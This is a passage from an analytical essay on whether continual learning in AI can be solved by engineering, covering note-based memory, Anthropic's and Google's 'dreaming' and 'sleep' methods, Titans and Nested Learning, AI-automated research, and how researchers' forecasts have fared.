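Only Sutton's objection to imitation rules out language models as a foundation. Dupoux and colleagues come close in objecting that current AI relies too much on language and too little on contact with the physical world. Their objection matters more for a household robot than for an agent that fixes software, which works entirely with text and programs.

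Researchers could help separate the two kinds of argument by running the linear algebra experiment twice. One copy of the model would keep its weights frozen and work only from the textbooks and its own notes. The other would also train every night on its exercises and mistakes. If only the second copy learned to solve new problems, Byrnes would be right about frozen weights, and known methods would have been enough to overcome the obstacle. If both failed at problems that a diligent student can solve after the same reading, the case for a new learning principle would be much stronger.

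## The case that the remaining work is engineering

People who think known methods will be enough disagree about which ones. Some think a model with frozen weights only needs to keep better notes. Others expect models to store what they read in their weights, using techniques that already work on a small scale. Either way, AI systems might do much of the remaining research.

### Good notes instead of new weights

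The most modest version of the case comes from an online essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent needs two things to do a job well: information about that job, and general ability.
2. Text can hold the information. Short notes stay in the context window all the time, and the agent looks up longer documentation when it needs it.
3. Developers can train models to write and use this text well.
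4. General ability improves whenever a developer releases a new model.
5. For most practical purposes, an agent therefore doesn't need to change its weights on the job.

The essay's author thinks notes often disappoint today because they are hard to write. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know, and then guess how the copy will react to the note. The author suggests training this skill directly. After a task, the model would write notes, and fresh copies would use them on further tasks. In a simple form, the reward would be

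$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i - \lambda\,\ell$$

where $r_i$ is a copy's score on further task *i*, ℓ is the length of the notes and λ sets the penalty for length. The author's rough guess at a good mixture is 89% similar tasks, 10% unrelated ones and 1% exact repeats. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note, which is what GPT-5.4 failed to do with its over-general lessons about puzzles.

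The author hadn't tried this, but Chen and colleagues also rewarded notes based on success on later tasks when they trained on the frozen lake, and this roughly tripled the benefit of earlier tasks. So the idea works at least in a small world where every task has the same hidden rules.

The essay also estimates how long the notes would fit. Suppose a context window holds a million tokens, the current task needs half of them, and the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each. The window then fills up after

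$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then the developer may have released a better model, which would receive the notes and compress them to make room for another 50 days of notes. An agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day could run for 500 days without compressing its notes.

The plan depends heavily on compression, and repeated rewriting damaged GPT-5.4's lessons. Detailed documentation gives a model something to check its notes against, but the model still has to identify which notes need checking.

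Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks programming already shows that reading can replace months on the job. In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with Patel, he said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new engineer might need six months to understand a large program, but the model reads it into its context. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is in the code, whereas a video editor's knowledge of an audience isn't written down.

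Some companies are trying to write such knowledge down. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up whose models learn how an organisation works, including the undocumented expertise of its staff, and use this to improve employees' prompts to other companies' models. Its co-founder Mark Girolami thinks the gap comes mainly from how companies design and deploy AI, and not necessarily from a limit of the architecture. He has a commercial interest in that view, and the article gives no results.

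### Do better notes help enough?

Newer models seem to get much more out of their notes than earlier models did. This weakens what used to be the strongest objection to the essay, that memory systems barely helped. The evidence for that objection included *Continual Learning Bench*, where dedicated memory systems had no clear advantage over leaving the whole history in the context.

In November 2026, Anthropic published *The components of agent memory*, a study of how its models use memory. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on the benchmark's database questions, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 and 0.644. If a perfect score is 1, memory gave both models about 53% of the possible improvement, roughly twice the 25% it gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original experiments.

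This is a large gain, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and the result covers only one of the benchmark's six jobs. The baseline was an agent with no memory, so the comparison doesn't show that notes work better than a long context.

Better models also seem to need less guidance about what to remember. A1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”* reports that Opus 5 lost much of the benefit of memory when instructed to record only failures, while the older Sonnet 4.6 lost less. This fits Seth Herd's diagnosis in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that usable memory systems already existed, but agents were too incompetent to decide for themselves what to store.

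Anthropic's study also covers "dreaming", in which a model reviews its records between sessions and corrects and organises its notes. While playing the video game Pokémon Red, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost. Claude then checked the note against the original record, corrected it and reached the next city. In a run without the correction, it kept doubling back. One example is not enough to tell how often dreaming finds errors or whether it adds new ones.

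A larger test used about 350,000 company documents, which Claude turned into a reference wiki. As the number of dreaming sessions rose from 2 to 128, the share of the 25 test questions it answered well enough rose from 13% to 48%. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised an overall score from 54% to 61%. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* describes a similar test on documents about company mergers, where a knowledge base built by dreaming gave 87% accuracy and ordinary search gave 73%. Both tests measure how well a model organises what other people wrote, but an agent that learns from its own mistakes also has to work out what went wrong.

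### The chess objection

Even perfect notes might not give an agent a deep skill. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* objected that a model can pick up the rules of chess from its context, but can't learn to play like the best humans from about as much experience as they had. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes in an unfamiliar game, and the next copy would play better. The reader accepted that a model can learn the rules this way but thought strong play requires practice that changes the player.

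The reader also estimated that storage and hardware are not the obstacles. At about $10 per million tokens, a provider could have a model read 85 gigabytes of learned, user-specific numbers for every token it writes. That is probably enough to encode many skills, but nobody knows how to encode a skill as deep as chess this way.

Epoch AI's board game experiments provide some evidence for each side. The best models now improve over ten games, but they gained little from longer practice. A model that levels off this early may have learned the main tricks without becoming an expert.

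How much this matters depends on the job. The essay's conclusion is plausible for much office work, which consists of applying ordinary skills to facts about one company. It is less plausible for a scientist who has to become fluent in a theory that her own project is developing.

### Connecting two large memories

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume. An overhang here means ability that goes unused because one part is missing. Models know more from training than any person does, and they can hold a 300-page book in a context of 128,000 tokens, but they have no way to move what they learn from the context into the weights. If small-scale methods for doing this also work in large models, and no other major obstacle appears, progress could speed up suddenly.

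One such method is Titans, a Google Research design from December 2024. It adds a small memory network whose weights keep changing while the model reads. The more an input surprises the memory, the more the memory changes:

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \rho_t\,\nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$M_t$ stands for the memory's weights after input $x_t$, and ℓ measures how badly the memory recalls what it should associate with that input. The gradient of ℓ gives the correction, and $\rho_t$ sets its size. $S_t$ carries over part of the recent surprise, so that the memory also stores what follows an unexpected event. $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets. The model learns how to set these quantities during ordinary training.

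Hope, Google's prototype for Nested Learning, extends this to parts that change at different speeds. In one experiment, researchers gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model such parts and had it learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. With ordinary in-context learning, the second language largely displaced the first. With three levels of memory, the model translated each language nearly as well as if it had learned that one alone.

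*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), Google's latest proposal, presents a method for moving knowledge from the context into long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes its two phases. While awake, the model holds new information in parts that change quickly. During sleep, it takes no input. It activates some unused weights, trains them to reproduce what the fast-changing parts held, and clears those parts for reuse. It then "dreams" by generating practice examples that mix different subjects, selecting the useful ones and training on them. Unlike Anthropic's dreaming, which edits text files, Google's changes the weights.

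The model that slept showed almost no loss of earlier languages when it learned new ones in sequence. It also learned facts from documents better than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. A separate paper with the same title, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, describes a method that also turns recent context into weights before clearing it, and tests the method on controlled synthetic tasks.

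### Why small experiments may not scale

The main objection to the overhang argument is that nobody has shown these methods working in a large model over a long series of tasks. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion, some 770 times as many as that version of Hope. The roboticist Chris Paxton said Hope seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", as Transformer reports. Ali Behrouz, Hope's lead researcher, also doubted that it would be enough to solve continual learning.

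A sequence of two languages is also very short. If an agent lost 1% of an old skill with each update and the losses compounded, it would keep 98% of the skill after two updates but only 8% after 250, which is about a working year of daily updates. A test with two languages could barely detect such a loss.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, shares the concern of Dupoux and colleagues that people still do much of the work in experiments like these, because they give the model neatly packaged material. A reader of the overhang essay suspects that the real bottleneck is a lack of suitable training data. Models learn to use long contexts mostly from books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. If the reader is right, Titans might already have a suitable architecture but lack the right training data.

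Recent work on larger models is encouraging but narrow. Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method described in Inc. Russia, trains models on invented news from 2030 to 2035. After this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 54% after training with another method. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database was still the better way to find them. The researchers haven't tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

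### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

If AI systems can do AI research, they may help developers solve continual learning. This argument assumes that ordinary research will solve the problem, that models can do much of that research without continual learning, and that their work will speed it up substantially. The argument doesn't depend on knowing now which method will work.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude led, and put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When it published the ratings in September, it also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

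A rising share of the work can coexist with a modest acceleration because the slowest parts come to dominate. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. This figure is only a rough guide, because models also speed up work that people lead, and projects differ in length. In early 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models made research 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Research that would once have taken ten years would take about eight and a half at Amodei's rate and a little over five at METR's, if research on continual learning sped up as much as everything else.

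Models have also begun to change other models. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports on work by Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing only 0.016% of its weights. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

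Two weeks later, researchers reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the main experiment, the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edits in the other five. Each session started from the original weights, so no improvement built on an earlier one. The experiment shows that a model can find a useful change to itself, but it does not show that the model can keep learning.

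Patel's objection that research may itself require learning from experience still has some force. An AI researcher that forgot why an approach had failed could lose much of the benefit of its speed by repeating mistakes. But research, like programming, leaves written records, so forgetting will probably slow automated research without stopping it.

Some experiments are hard to speed up, however capable the researcher is. Testing whether an agent still improves after six months with real customers takes at least six months. A laboratory can simulate the work, but the simulation may leave out the delayed, ambiguous feedback that makes learning on the job difficult.

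### How the forecasts have fared

Amodei made his best-known comment on the problem in a podcast that premiered on 30 July 2025. He said there is "maybe some evidence" that this is "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems" (The Singju Post, 2025), and he expected scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve it. His example was reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier until reinforcement learning largely overcame it. But this is only one favourable example, and researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting since 1989.

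He also thought longer contexts would fill many of the gaps, and saw no reason a context couldn't hold 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime. In early 2026, several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens, roughly a hundredth of that length.

Amodei's 2025 remark set no deadline. In his early 2026 interview with Patel, he saw "a good chance" that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, which means by early 2028. He added that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without it.

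His colleague Sholto Douglas set an earlier date. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), he predicted on the No Priors podcast that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December, Anthropic had released dreaming for Claude agents, and PaperAgent, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs*, reported that OpenAI had introduced a version too. Google had published its sleep method but had not announced a product that used it. According to Turing Post, a 2026 survey of the field found that existing methods work in limited settings but don't yet provide smooth learning across tasks and over time.

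Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. Agents make better use of notes than they did a year earlier. But no laboratory has published evidence of an agent that keeps improving over months of varied work, and Anthropic's dreaming doesn't change the model's underlying abilities. His prediction therefore looks premature, unless a laboratory has a much better system that it hasn't disclosed.

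Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes a position in between, in effect that the problem is tractable but difficult. He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models and thinks the field is "three or four or five" important papers away from a solution. He therefore doubts that bigger models and better notes will be enough, but he doesn't see a barrier that would take decades to remove. His forecast is hard to check because it has no date, and people may recognise the important papers only years later. Titans, Nested Learning and the sleep method may or may not be among them.

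### Results that would change the argument

Measuring gain for long enough would test the case for notes. Suppose an agent with frozen weights solves 50% of its tasks without experience, 60% after a month of work, 66% after three months and 71% after six. If the improvement extended to new kinds of task at the same company, good notes would seem to be enough for that job. If the agent instead stayed at 60% from the second month on, even though its records contained the right lessons and it retrieved them reliably, better storage could add little.

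New model releases complicate this test. *Prosaic Continual Learning* relies on them to improve general ability, so an agent's score might rise from 60% to 75% only because its developer replaced the model. The agent should therefore be compared with a copy of the new model that has no notes. If that copy scores 70%, experience now adds 5 points, down from 10.

The overhang argument needs evidence that a large model can update its weights hundreds of times, keep its old abilities and outperform the same model using good notes instead of updates. If forgetting grew steadily worse with more updates, the small experiments would have been misleading. The best evidence for research automation would be a method that AI systems developed largely by themselves and that passed the same test.

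If an agent stopped improving at a job, that wouldn't by itself prove that the obstacle is fundamental, because the agent might have learned everything there was to learn. Researchers would need to know that more could be learned, for example by seeing that people who started the same job at the same time were still improving. If those people increasingly outperformed agents that had excellent notes, regular weight updates and the same feedback, it would become much harder to argue that only engineering remained.
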